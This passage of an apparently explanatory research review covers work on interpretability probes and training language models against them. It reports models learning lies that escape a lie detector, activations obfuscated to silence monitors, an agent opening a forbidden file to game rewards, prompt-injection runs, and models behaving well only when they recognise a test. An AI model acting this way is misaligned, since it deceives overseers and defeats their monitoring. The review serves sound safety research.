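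Changes of the other kind activate a *dormant pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Suppose we add a unit to the readout in the refusal example that computes

max(0, z₁ − z₂ − 1).

Natural activations have equal coordinates, so this unit's value is always 0. After a developer matches z₂, harmful requests have coordinates (2, 0) and the unit's value is 1. If a later layer uses this unit to cancel refusals only when the request is in French, the model will still refuse harmful requests in English but comply with those in French. A developer who checks the probe and tests the model only in English will conclude that the edit had no effect on behavior.

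Grant and colleagues edited one class B activation in a small network so that the network treated it as class A. The edit worked only through a dormant pathway. When they replaced the edited activation with the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the normally dormant unit switched off and the network no longer answered "A".

Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of intervening on real models, one of which adds the difference between average activations. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, though this alone doesn't show that they activated dormant pathways. In a synthetic task, training an intervention to stay close to natural activations reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering the intervention's accuracy. Interventions that stayed closer also tended to work better on new classes.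 Grant and colleagues warn that staying closer reduces the risk of activating dormant pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

### Probes that detect the situation instead of the action

A probe may be silent because it never detected the behavior. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) examines whether signals in a model's activations can predict a harmful action before the model takes it. The paper tests three methods, each on a different model.

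The test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (AUROC 1.000). But the signal stayed below its alarm threshold in all 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where Qwen continued an unsafe course of action that someone else had started for it.

Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of unsafe openings written for the model to continue. The probes identified the prompt's topic area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome. When trained on one topic area and tested on another, these behavior probes did no better than that guess in five of six combinations.

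The test on Gemma-3-27B used directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The directions tracked emotional meaning. But when two prompts began identically, the model's states were indistinguishable until the text differed, so the signal depended on what the model had already read and could not predict a later divergence. Steering along the emotion directions changed behavior, but so did steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography, so it is doubtful that emotion caused the change.

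These results might mean that the activations contain little information about the coming action, or that the probes had learned the wrong distinction. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. In the benchmark Sinha used, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, a user asks when the next yoga class is, and a calendar entry tells the agent to delete a file.

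Sinha recorded 280 agent runs of Qwen2.5-7B. In 141 runs the agent made an unsafe tool call, in 99 it was attacked but made no unsafe call, and in 40 there was no attack. A probe trained to separate the unsafe runs from all the others raised an alarm before the unsafe call in all 141 unsafe runs. It also raised an alarm in all 99 runs where the agent was attacked but stayed safe. Among the runs with an attack, the probe's AUROC for predicting an unsafe call was only 0.672.

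Sinha then trained probes only on runs with an attack, so detecting the attack no longer helped. The same type of probe now reached 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. The activations had therefore contained information about the action. Sinha suggests that Fomin and colleagues' results could have the same cause, but did not rerun their experiments.

The information was available without looking inside the model, since a classifier that saw only the prompt text did as well as the logistic probe (0.855). Qwen's own predictions of whether it would comply scored only 0.615. The probe trained on the mixed set of runs learned different things in other models. In Mistral-7B it predicted the unsafe call fairly well (0.835) but tended to give attacked runs lower scores than clean ones, while in OLMo-2-7B it detected both the attack and the coming action.

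Other probes do seem to give an early warning. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted three steps in advance whether an agent would fail a simulated household task, with an AUROC of 0.989, far better than predictions from the agent's behavior. But an agent that is about to fail a long task may already have lost track of its goal, and the probe could be detecting that. Detecting it would be useful for stopping a failing run, but it is easier than predicting a single harmful decision.

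### When the model needs the information

Information that survives an intervention may be a harmless leftover, like the phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, or it may be necessary for good behavior. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech from BERT lowered its accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on hidden determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. In one sentence, the altered model replaced "and" with "rotate". A model may similarly need to represent toxicity to avoid toxic text, so Singh and colleagues aim to steer models toward harmless text instead of erasing their ability to recognize toxic text.

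In 99 of Sinha's runs, Qwen was attacked but did not carry out the attacker's instruction, which shows that a model can represent a threat and still behave well. The probe perfectly distinguished these runs from those without an attack, so Qwen's activations contained information about the injected text. Sinha didn't test whether Qwen needed this information to stay safe. If it did, a developer who silenced the probe by making activations in attacked runs look like those in clean runs could make the agent more likely to obey the attacker.

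## What happens when a model is trained against a probe?

The methods described so far use the probe only to check the model, but a developer can also train the model to lower the probe's score. The score takes little compute, and a deception probe may detect lies that a human grader would miss. But once training targets the score, a low score is no longer independent evidence of good behavior. Researchers have trained models whose activations stopped triggering monitors while the unwanted behavior continued, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* lists such obfuscated activations as one possible result of training against a deception detector.

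### Three ways to use a probe's score

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and let s(z(x, y)) be the probe's score on the activations for that reply. The model's average score on x is

Σ_y π(y|x) · s(z(x, y)).

Changing the model's weights can change both factors. By the product rule, the gradient is

Σ_y s(z(x, y)) · ∇π(y|x) + Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇s(z(x, y)).

Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first sum changes how often the model gives each reply, while the second changes the score of a reply whose words stay the same. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents the same split and uses it to compare training methods.

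A *probe loss* adds the score to the training loss and sends the gradient back through the probe, so the gradient includes the second sum. For a linear probe, s = w·z + b, this sum pushes activations along −w. In the two-number refusal example, a probe loss would push the activations for harmful requests from (2, 2) toward (2, 0), so the probe would stop detecting them while the output stayed the same. In a real network, the same weights usually affect both numbers, so the behavior may change too.

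A *probe reward* treats the probe's score as a plain number, so no gradient flows through the probe. The model writes several replies, each reply loses reward in proportion to its score, and training makes the replies with higher reward more likely. Suppose the model tells the truth 50% of the time (score 0.1), tells an obvious lie 40% of the time (score 0.9), and tells a lie worded to score low 10% of the time (score 0.1). The average score is 0.42. Training makes the obvious lie rarer because it scores above the average, and makes both the truth and the disguised lie more common because they score below it.

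Activations can still shift under a probe reward, because the weights that determine the replies also determine the activations. If such a shift happens to lower the probe's score for obvious lies, later updates will penalize those lies less. But no part of the gradient pushes toward this shift.

With a *frozen-copy reward*, a copy of the model from before training reads each reply, and the probe scores the copy's activations. These depend only on the text, so the trained model can't increase its reward by altering its own activations. But the disguised lie still earns as much reward as the truth, because the probe gives both the same low score.

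### A toxicity probe used in two ways

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, on toxic online comments. This would normally make the model more toxic, but they added the toxicity probability from a frozen probe at layer 20 to the loss.

They also used probes to choose training examples for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest the rejected one. No gradient passes through the probe, and the scores come from the model as it was before training, so this method resembles a frozen-copy reward. For comparison, they chose the pairs in another run with a classifier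 that reads only the text.

The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUROC of three kinds of probe after fine-tuning. Held-out probes were trained before the fine-tuning but not used in it. Wehner and Fritz trained the fresh probes on the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, about 22% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
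|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with a probe loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probe loss reduced toxicity only from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies on 100 prompts, and this result comes from a single training run. Increasing the weight of the probe loss a thousandfold didn't help consistently either.

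One likely reason is that the penalty applied to the model's activations on toxic training comments, not on its own replies. Those comments were fixed, so the model could lower the penalty only by representing the same text differently, which doesn't directly teach it to write less toxic text.

DPO roughly halved toxicity when the text classifier chose the preference pairs, and reduced it by over a third when probes chose them. Surprisingly, probes worked better after probe-guided DPO than after classifier-guided DPO. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. This is hard to judge from one run, especially since neither kind of DPO sends a gradient through a probe.

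The high AUROCs also don't guarantee that an alarm with a fixed threshold still works, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks replies. Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, which would keep the ranking intact but leave more toxic replies below the old threshold.

### Updating the probe during training

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, applied a probe loss to the model's own replies. For each token, the loss is

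max(0, 1 + s(z)),

which is zero once the score is at or below −1. A second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. They tested this on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the refusal behavior, so both models complied with many harmful requests at the start.

When the probe was frozen, the model's activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept giving harmful replies. Libon and colleagues then updated the probe after every training step, using the current model's activations on the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. This made the model substantially less harmful, and it kept at least 95% of its general ability.

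Updating the probe helps because moving activations across the old boundary then lowers the loss only briefly. If the model still represents harmful and harmless text differently, the updated probe will detect the difference and the loss will rise again. The model can then lower the loss by writing different text.

The trained models rarely refused, and their new text wasn't always what a developer would want. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama treated "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Removing the harmful instructions is a real change in behavior, but it isn't the same as learning to decline.

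Libon and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes. In one example, a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the claim was false. The trained model was also more honest on a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes. In both the harmfulness and the honesty experiments, newly trained linear probes worked about as well on the trained model as probes did on the original.

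### When undetected lies earn the most

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when the training signal rewards the bad behavior, which it didn't in the experiments above. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one example, the system prompt states that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the context.

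In the study's scenario, a company has many cheap labelers, who prefer lies they don't recognize, and a few expensive ones, who can recognize lies. A logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples, serves as the lie detector, and an expensive labeler checks each reply it flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labelers with fixed rewards: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

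They turned these rewards into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability of preferring a reply with reward a to one with reward b as

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Labelers therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time. The paper gives the second figure as 5%, but that would require a reward gap of 3, and the gap is 2.

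If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie earns a reward of 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the reward for the truth once t is above one third. Above that rate, a model that can't tell which lies the detector will miss should be honest, and lying earns more than honesty only if the model learns to produce lies that escape detection.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these preferences with DPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model wrote eight replies to each question, and a separate reward model trained on the preferences scored them. GRPO also included a KL penalty, which lowered the reward as replies became less likely under a mostly honest reference model.

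When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their replies. At high detection rates, it produced honest models. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates, but this isn't a large improvement on the original Llama model, which lied 22% of the time.

| Method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Trained model's replies that were lies |
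|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO trains the model on a fixed pair of replies to each question, so the model gets little information about which features of a lie help it escape detection. GRPO lets the model try different wordings and learn which ones the reward model scores higher. This extra exploration, usually an advantage in training, made evasion easier to learn here.

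The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The penalty works by keeping the model close to the reference model, which was honest here, so it wouldn't help if the reference model were deceptive.

When Cundy and Gleave made the reward model more accurate by training it on the true rewards instead of the noisy preferences, GRPO produced deceptive models even at higher detection rates than before. The more accurately a reward model predicts the detector's mistakes, the more the trained model can learn from it about how to exploit them.

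The models in this experiment evaded the probe by changing their text, not by obfuscating their activations. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the *original* model's activations, both when labeling the data and in their main evaluation, so changes in the trained model's own activations couldn't affect those scores. The scores also remained somewhat informative. Most lies from the deceptive GRPO model scored below the alarm threshold, but many of them still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

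### Rewarding corrections

Hallucinations are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking for them is slow because someone has to look up each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a faster substitute. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, label claims and corrections written by Gemma-3-12B, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels.

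One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another flags those that are probably false. In a separate conversation, the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. During training, other probes on a frozen copy of the model score the retractions and corrections, and a judge model checks that they are readable and on topic.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it doesn't come from training. Prasad and colleagues divide it as follows.

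| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10% |
| Corrections placed in an answer improve the rest of it | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13% |

Only the first row is the effect of training on the model's ordinary answers. The other two require the probes to run while the model writes, and the full result also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction and keep the one with the best score. Goodfire's own summary, also titled *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections from the *untrained* model already gave a 24.9% reduction through their effect on the rest of the answer. (Goodfire is the interpretability company where the authors work.)

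The 10% reduction still appears to be a real improvement. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't reduce hallucinations by saying less. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the trained model could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

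The reward probes also kept working on the trained model. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was about the same whether the probes ran on the trained model or on the frozen copy. Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". This experiment doesn't really compare the two, because the reward was computed on the frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations could not by itself raise it. The result shows that 360 steps of this training left the probes usable. The probe that flags false claims was never part of the reward, so the fact that it still works is little evidence about what happens when a model is trained against a probe.

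### The same task with and without a gradient through the probe

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, compared all three uses of a score. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives an interval containing the target and forbids the model to open a file that states the target exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model gets them, raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

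Fel and colleagues then subtracted a probe's score for forbidden file access from the reward. This nearly eliminated the cheating, whether they computed the score with or without a gradient, or on a separate frozen model. By the end, the models solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file. It probably helped that the models had another easy way to earn the full reward, since the target was always the lowest number in the interval. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, by contrast, an undetected lie earned twice the reward of telling the truth.

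When training used a gradient through the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy on file-access decisions fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. With the other two methods, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly trained linear probe reached 97% or 98% with all three methods.

A second experiment used the harmfulness setup of Libon and colleagues, with a reward based on the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers. The table gives results for Mistral first and Llama second. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and the safe requests sound dangerous but are harmless.

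| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 98% / 98% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Probe loss, updated probe | 0.21 / 0.30 | 98% / 90% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Reward on the current model | 0.01 / 0.02 | 80% / 80% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Reward on a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 80% / 86% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The rewards reduced harmfulness more than the probe loss did, but also made the models refuse more safe requests. The rewards barely reduced the original probe's accuracy, while the probe loss reduced it a lot. Newly trained linear probes again recovered most of the lost accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86.

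The probe loss differs from the rewards in the table in more than its gradient, so Fel and colleagues ran two controls. When they used the probe as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added a probe loss on the model's activations to a loss that affected only its choice of words, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. This is good evidence that the gradient through the probe causes most of the drop in AUROC, although each setting had only one training run.

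Longer training exposed problems with both approaches. After 400 updates with the probe loss, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers *below* safe ones. Some activations also grew past a cutoff above which training excluded them from the loss, so the loss could fall without any improvement in behavior. Under the frozen-copy reward, the answers eventually turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which got low harmfulness scores but were useless.

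### Penalizing use instead of presence

Because a model may need to represent a concept such as harmfulness to behave well, Fel and colleagues also tried penalizing how much the output *depends* on a concept. If v is the concept's direction and h(z) is now a single output score, one such penalty is the average of

(∇h(z) · v)².

It is zero when a small move along v doesn't change the output, even if z still contains the concept.

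They tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds in which every training image of a water bird showed water in the background. A normally trained image model relied on the background, and its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Several versions of the penalty raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With the version described above, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, so the model had mostly stopped using information it still represented.

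The result changed when the penalty multiplied ∇h(z) · v by z · v, which lets the model bring the penalty to zero by removing the concept from z instead of ignoring it. In the last layer, this version made both the original probe and a fresh nonlinear probe fail. When the penalty used a fixed direction throughout training, the model began to encode the background along a new direction. Fel and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the direction every 100 steps.

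### Should anyone train on interpretability tools?

Some researchers think developers should never use interpretability tools in training. Wehner and Fritz note that this practice is known as "The Most Forbidden Technique", after an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. They argue that a developer who trains only on a model's outputs can still inspect its activations for problems that don't show up in the outputs. Training on the activations too may spoil this check, just as a test becomes useless once its questions appear in the training data.

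Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, one of several defenses of this research published in 2026, concedes that simply backpropagating through a probe tends to make the probe fail without changing the behavior. It argues that other methods, such as frozen-copy rewards, avoid this problem, and that developers could use different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, while tests before release can be slower and more thorough.

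The tools must be independent for this to work. Goodfire acknowledges that many of them share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits their independence. Reading a different layer may not make a probe independent enough either. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, the probe loss acted on layer 19, but probes fitted before training became less accurate from about layer 6 onward.

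Other defenders point out that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Training on outputs can teach a model to produce replies that merely look good, so they see no reason to forbid training on activations before testing whether it is worse. Developers might also learn things from activations that they can't learn from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. And training against a probe can work even if the probe can be evaded, as long as evasion is harder to learn than the behavior the developer wants.

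The evidence so far broadly supports this last argument, but the outcome depends heavily on the incentives. Qwen stopped opening the forbidden file when it had an equally rewarding alternative. Llama learned to lie undetected when lying earned more reward than telling the truth and the detector missed enough of the lies.

Critics reply that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If a method appears to stop a model from cheating, developers may adopt it without an independent way to check whether the cheating is only hidden. Defenders answer that this is a reason to study the methods now, and that interpretability tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the final test of a model's safety. Some people on both sides accept the research but would object to using these methods on today's most capable models.

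Supporters of the research disagree about whether to update probes during training. Libon and colleagues found that their probe loss worked only with updates. Others worry that repeated updates could eventually make every linear probe fail, not only the one used in training. Fel and colleagues produced this result in a small artificial network by repeatedly deleting the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When they updated the direction every 20 steps or less often, the network encoded the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could find. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but a small nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly, and the network still used it.

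The language models showed little sign of such nonlinear encoding. After they were trained against updated harmfulness probes, fresh nonlinear probes had AUROCs only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than linear ones, and the gain was similar in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty. Libon and colleagues present their results as evidence against a categorical ban, which seems fair for models of up to 14 billion parameters and the two properties they tested. Fel and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their mostly favorable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

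The case for allowing such training relies heavily on fresh probes, which need labeled examples of the behavior. Harmful text is easy to label, but the deception developers most want to detect is the kind graders miss, and probes trained on easier examples may not transfer to it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment with models trained by reinforcement learning to write code. Fresh probes for cheating on that task still worked after training, but those for deception in general did much worse.

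## How can one tell a real change from a hidden one?

After a developer matches a model's activations or trains the model against a probe, the probe may stop flagging the model. To find out what changed, the developer can grade the model's replies, look for information that remains in its activations, or change those activations and observe the output.

### Grading replies to new kinds of prompt

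The most direct test is to give the model prompts with known right answers and count its wrong answers. This measures the target error itself, so it catches any failure on those prompts, even when the activations match perfectly.

The test prompts should differ in kind from the training prompts. After self-other overlap training, Mistral 7B rarely deceived the burglar but still deceived Bob in almost every Treasure Hunt test. The right answer should also differ from the one the model would give if it followed a shortcut, such as always naming the last room.

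Unlabeled activations can't replace this test. The hidden terms λ and η in the bounds on target error depend on target labels, and a developer who has those labels can measure the error directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy without target labels unless the available data and assumptions about the shift together determine how those labels depend on the inputs.

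Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever some feature is present. In the source data, half the correct answers are "yes", and the feature is present in 90% of "yes" cases and 30% of "no" cases, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the target data, the feature is present in 90% of all cases. If the feature predicts the answer as well as before, the target accuracy would be about 76%. If only the frequency of the answers has changed, the correct answer must be "yes" in every target case, and the accuracy would be 90%. The unlabeled data fit both explanations, and collecting more wouldn't show which is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same limit.

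If graders find no bad replies to 300 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of bad replies is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way, so the model may still fail on other kinds of prompts. A model that recognizes the test may also behave differently elsewhere.

### Training a fresh probe

Training a fresh probe on the changed model's activations tests whether a linear classifier can still separate good replies from bad ones. This can detect cases where the old probe fails only because the information has moved to a new direction, but it can't show whether the model's behavior has changed.

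In the experiments by Libon and colleagues, harmful replies persisted unless the probe was updated during training. Yet fresh probes had almost the same AUROC whether the model had been trained against a frozen linear probe or an updated one. On Mistral, their AUROC was 0.88 after training against the frozen probe and 0.87 after training against the updated one. On Llama, it was 0.90 in both cases.

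A fresh probe's score also depends on its training examples. Libon and colleagues trained fresh deception probes on one dataset and tested them on another, in which users pressure the model to lie. The AUROC was only 0.72 for the model trained against a linear probe, but it was 0.73 for the original model. Without the original model's score, a developer could wrongly conclude that the training had hidden the deception.

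### An invented example with three models

In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes three copies of a model that gives bad replies to 40% of test prompts. On the original model, a probe has an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it scores a random bad reply higher than a random good reply 98% of the time. On each fine-tuned copy, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The developer tests all probes on one fixed set of good and bad replies, because a model that rarely misbehaves would produce too few bad ones.

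| Model | Old probe | Fresh probe | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | – | 40% |
| A | 0.52 | 0.95 | 38% |
| B | 0.52 | 0.95 | 3% |
| C | 0.52 | 0.51 | 38% |

The old probe no longer detects the problem in Model A, but the model's behavior has not clearly improved. Even with 1,000 test prompts per model, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The fresh probe could be used as a monitor, at least until someone trains the model against it.

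Model B's behavior has improved on the tested prompts. The only evidence for this is the graded replies, since each probe scores A and B the same. The fresh probe's high score is no cause for concern, because a model may need to recognize harmful text to avoid writing it.

A low rate of bad replies doesn't mean the other replies are good. In the models that Libon and colleagues selected after training with updated harmfulness probes, a large share of the responses to harmful prompts were broken text, especially in Mistral.

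Model C has the worst result because the bad behavior continues and linear probes can no longer detect it. The model may encode the difference between good and bad replies in a nonlinear form, or it may have lost the difference at the probed layer, which may make later layers less able to avoid bad replies.

### Trying a richer probe

A small neural network used as a probe can detect nonlinear patterns that a linear probe misses. If this nonlinear probe scored 0.95 on model C, the information would still be in the probed layer's activations. A score near 0.5 would make it more likely that the information is gone from that layer, but other layers could still hold it.

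Richer probes can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, so developers should score it on examples left out of its training.

A probe could succeed on new examples even if the model never worked out the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a model's activations are enough to reconstruct the exact prompt, so a powerful enough probe could recover the prompt and work out the answer itself. Its success would show only that the answer can be computed from the activations, which is true of almost anything that follows from the prompt.

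### Comparing activations within each class

Another test compares source and target activations only among cases with the same right answer. It can catch conditional shift, which comparing overall distributions misses. In the two-number version of the ally-and-rival game, comparing only cases with the same flag value would show that matching the distributions had reversed the rival's activations.

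The same approach can reveal what an erasure method leaves in place. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) erases a concept, then trains separate linear probes within each task class. It finds that a concept can be hard to detect overall but still detectable within each class, as with the chest tubes in He and colleagues' X-rays.

This test needs target labels, so it can't replace grading. It also doesn't show whether the readout uses the differences it finds.

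### Reconstructing what an edit removed

A reconstruction test trains a decoder to recover the original activations from the edited ones. It detects edits that merge inputs the model must distinguish. Such merging can give rise to η in Johansson and colleagues' bound.

When an edit is supposed to erase a concept, full reconstruction should fail. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, therefore give the decoder the erased concept as an extra input. If x is the original activation, c the concept, z the edited activation and d the decoder, they minimize

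average of |x − d(z, c)|² + weight × (statistical dependence between z and c).

If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept c, then z provably keeps everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the concept, but in the X-rays the diagnosis and the chest tube were not independent.

Reconstruction error can be small even when important information is lost. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance, and an edit deletes the one that encodes the secret flag. The decoder can recover everything else, so the error is about 0.02% of the total variance, but the readout can no longer give the right answer.

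The test is less useful for fine-tuned models, because their activations almost surely still determine the prompt, however much their behavior has changed. Even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt doesn't show which information the readout uses.

### Restoring the removed component

A researcher can test whether the later layers can still produce the bad behavior by putting the removed component back while the model runs. If the behavior returns, those layers still can, and the training may have removed only its trigger. Model B's improvement would then be real on the tested prompts but might be easy to undo.

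Researchers often use this test on *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget something, such as hazardous knowledge. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restores features from the original model and treats a rise in accuracy as evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without deleting it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses a similar method to measure how much knowledge can be recovered. Its gold standard is a model trained without the data to be forgotten.

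A recovery can be misleading because the restored activations may already contain the answer. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tested for this by giving the original model and an unlearned model the same multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, then copying the original model's activations into the unlearned model. The unlearned model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version, so the copied activations had supplied the answer.

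Adding the same vector for every question avoids this problem, because one vector can't contain the answers to many different questions. In a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge with a method called RMU, accuracy on questions about that knowledge rose from 31% to 55% when the researchers added twice the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at one layer. Removing a direction computed only from the unlearned model raised accuracy to 49%, so the model had kept much of the knowledge.

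A failed restoration does not prove deletion either, because the researcher may have restored the wrong part of the network. Suppose a unit computes max(0, s − 5), where s is 1 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. Its output is 0 for both, but lowering the offset from 5 to 2 makes it respond to harmful requests. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network in which restoring one such offset partly recovered a suppressed feature. The same repair could fail when training could also change the internal representation.

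Jayabahu steered the model that lied to the rival along a direction that let a probe recover the secret bit perfectly. With 1,000 rival prompts per condition, small pushes had no consistent effect on the answers. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on that direction, but larger pushes might have had an effect. The model also never told the rival the truth before steering, so the test could detect only an increase in truthfulness.

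Removing features can also help distinguish what a probe uses from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features that affect both the probe and the model with features that affect only the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behavior.

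### Models that behave alike but differ inside

A probe can stop detecting a difference between two models even if their behavior hasn't changed. Two models can also behave identically while differing inside. For example, suppose two tiny networks compute w₂ × w₁ × x, one with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the other with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both output x for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

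One training step on the example x = 1, with a desired output of 2, half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, changes the first network's output to about 1.21x and the second's to about 11.01x. Networks with different weights can therefore respond differently to training even when their current outputs are the same.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove more generally that even unlimited testing of a model's outputs can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after a single update. They also built language models that passed standard tests but misbehaved after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. On one set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses from a modified Llama model fell from 95% to 9%, while the ordinary version stayed at 97%. The effect depended on the training data, as the modified model still responded safely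 92% of the time after a step on math problems.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues found a similar gap without updating the weights (*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, 2026). They built models that refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and a fixed probe gave both versions nearly identical scores. But small, optimized changes to the activations at one middle layer made the modified models comply with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size produced at most 12% compliance.

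They then copied activations from the modified models into the originals. The originals complied with 17% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 13% when they received their own activations. The activations therefore differed in a way that affected behavior, although the probe had missed it.

Both teams created these models deliberately, so the results show what is possible but not how common it is. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. Jiang and colleagues also tested four publicly released models with safety training and found no large hidden weakness. Of these, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push in a harmful direction and 8 after a random push.

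A model may also behave well only when it recognizes a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that good results on a finite set of tests can't distinguish such a model from one that behaves well everywhere. The paper also describes a small Llama model trained to comply with the rules when the prompt clearly signals an evaluation. The model complied less reliably when the signal was less explicit.

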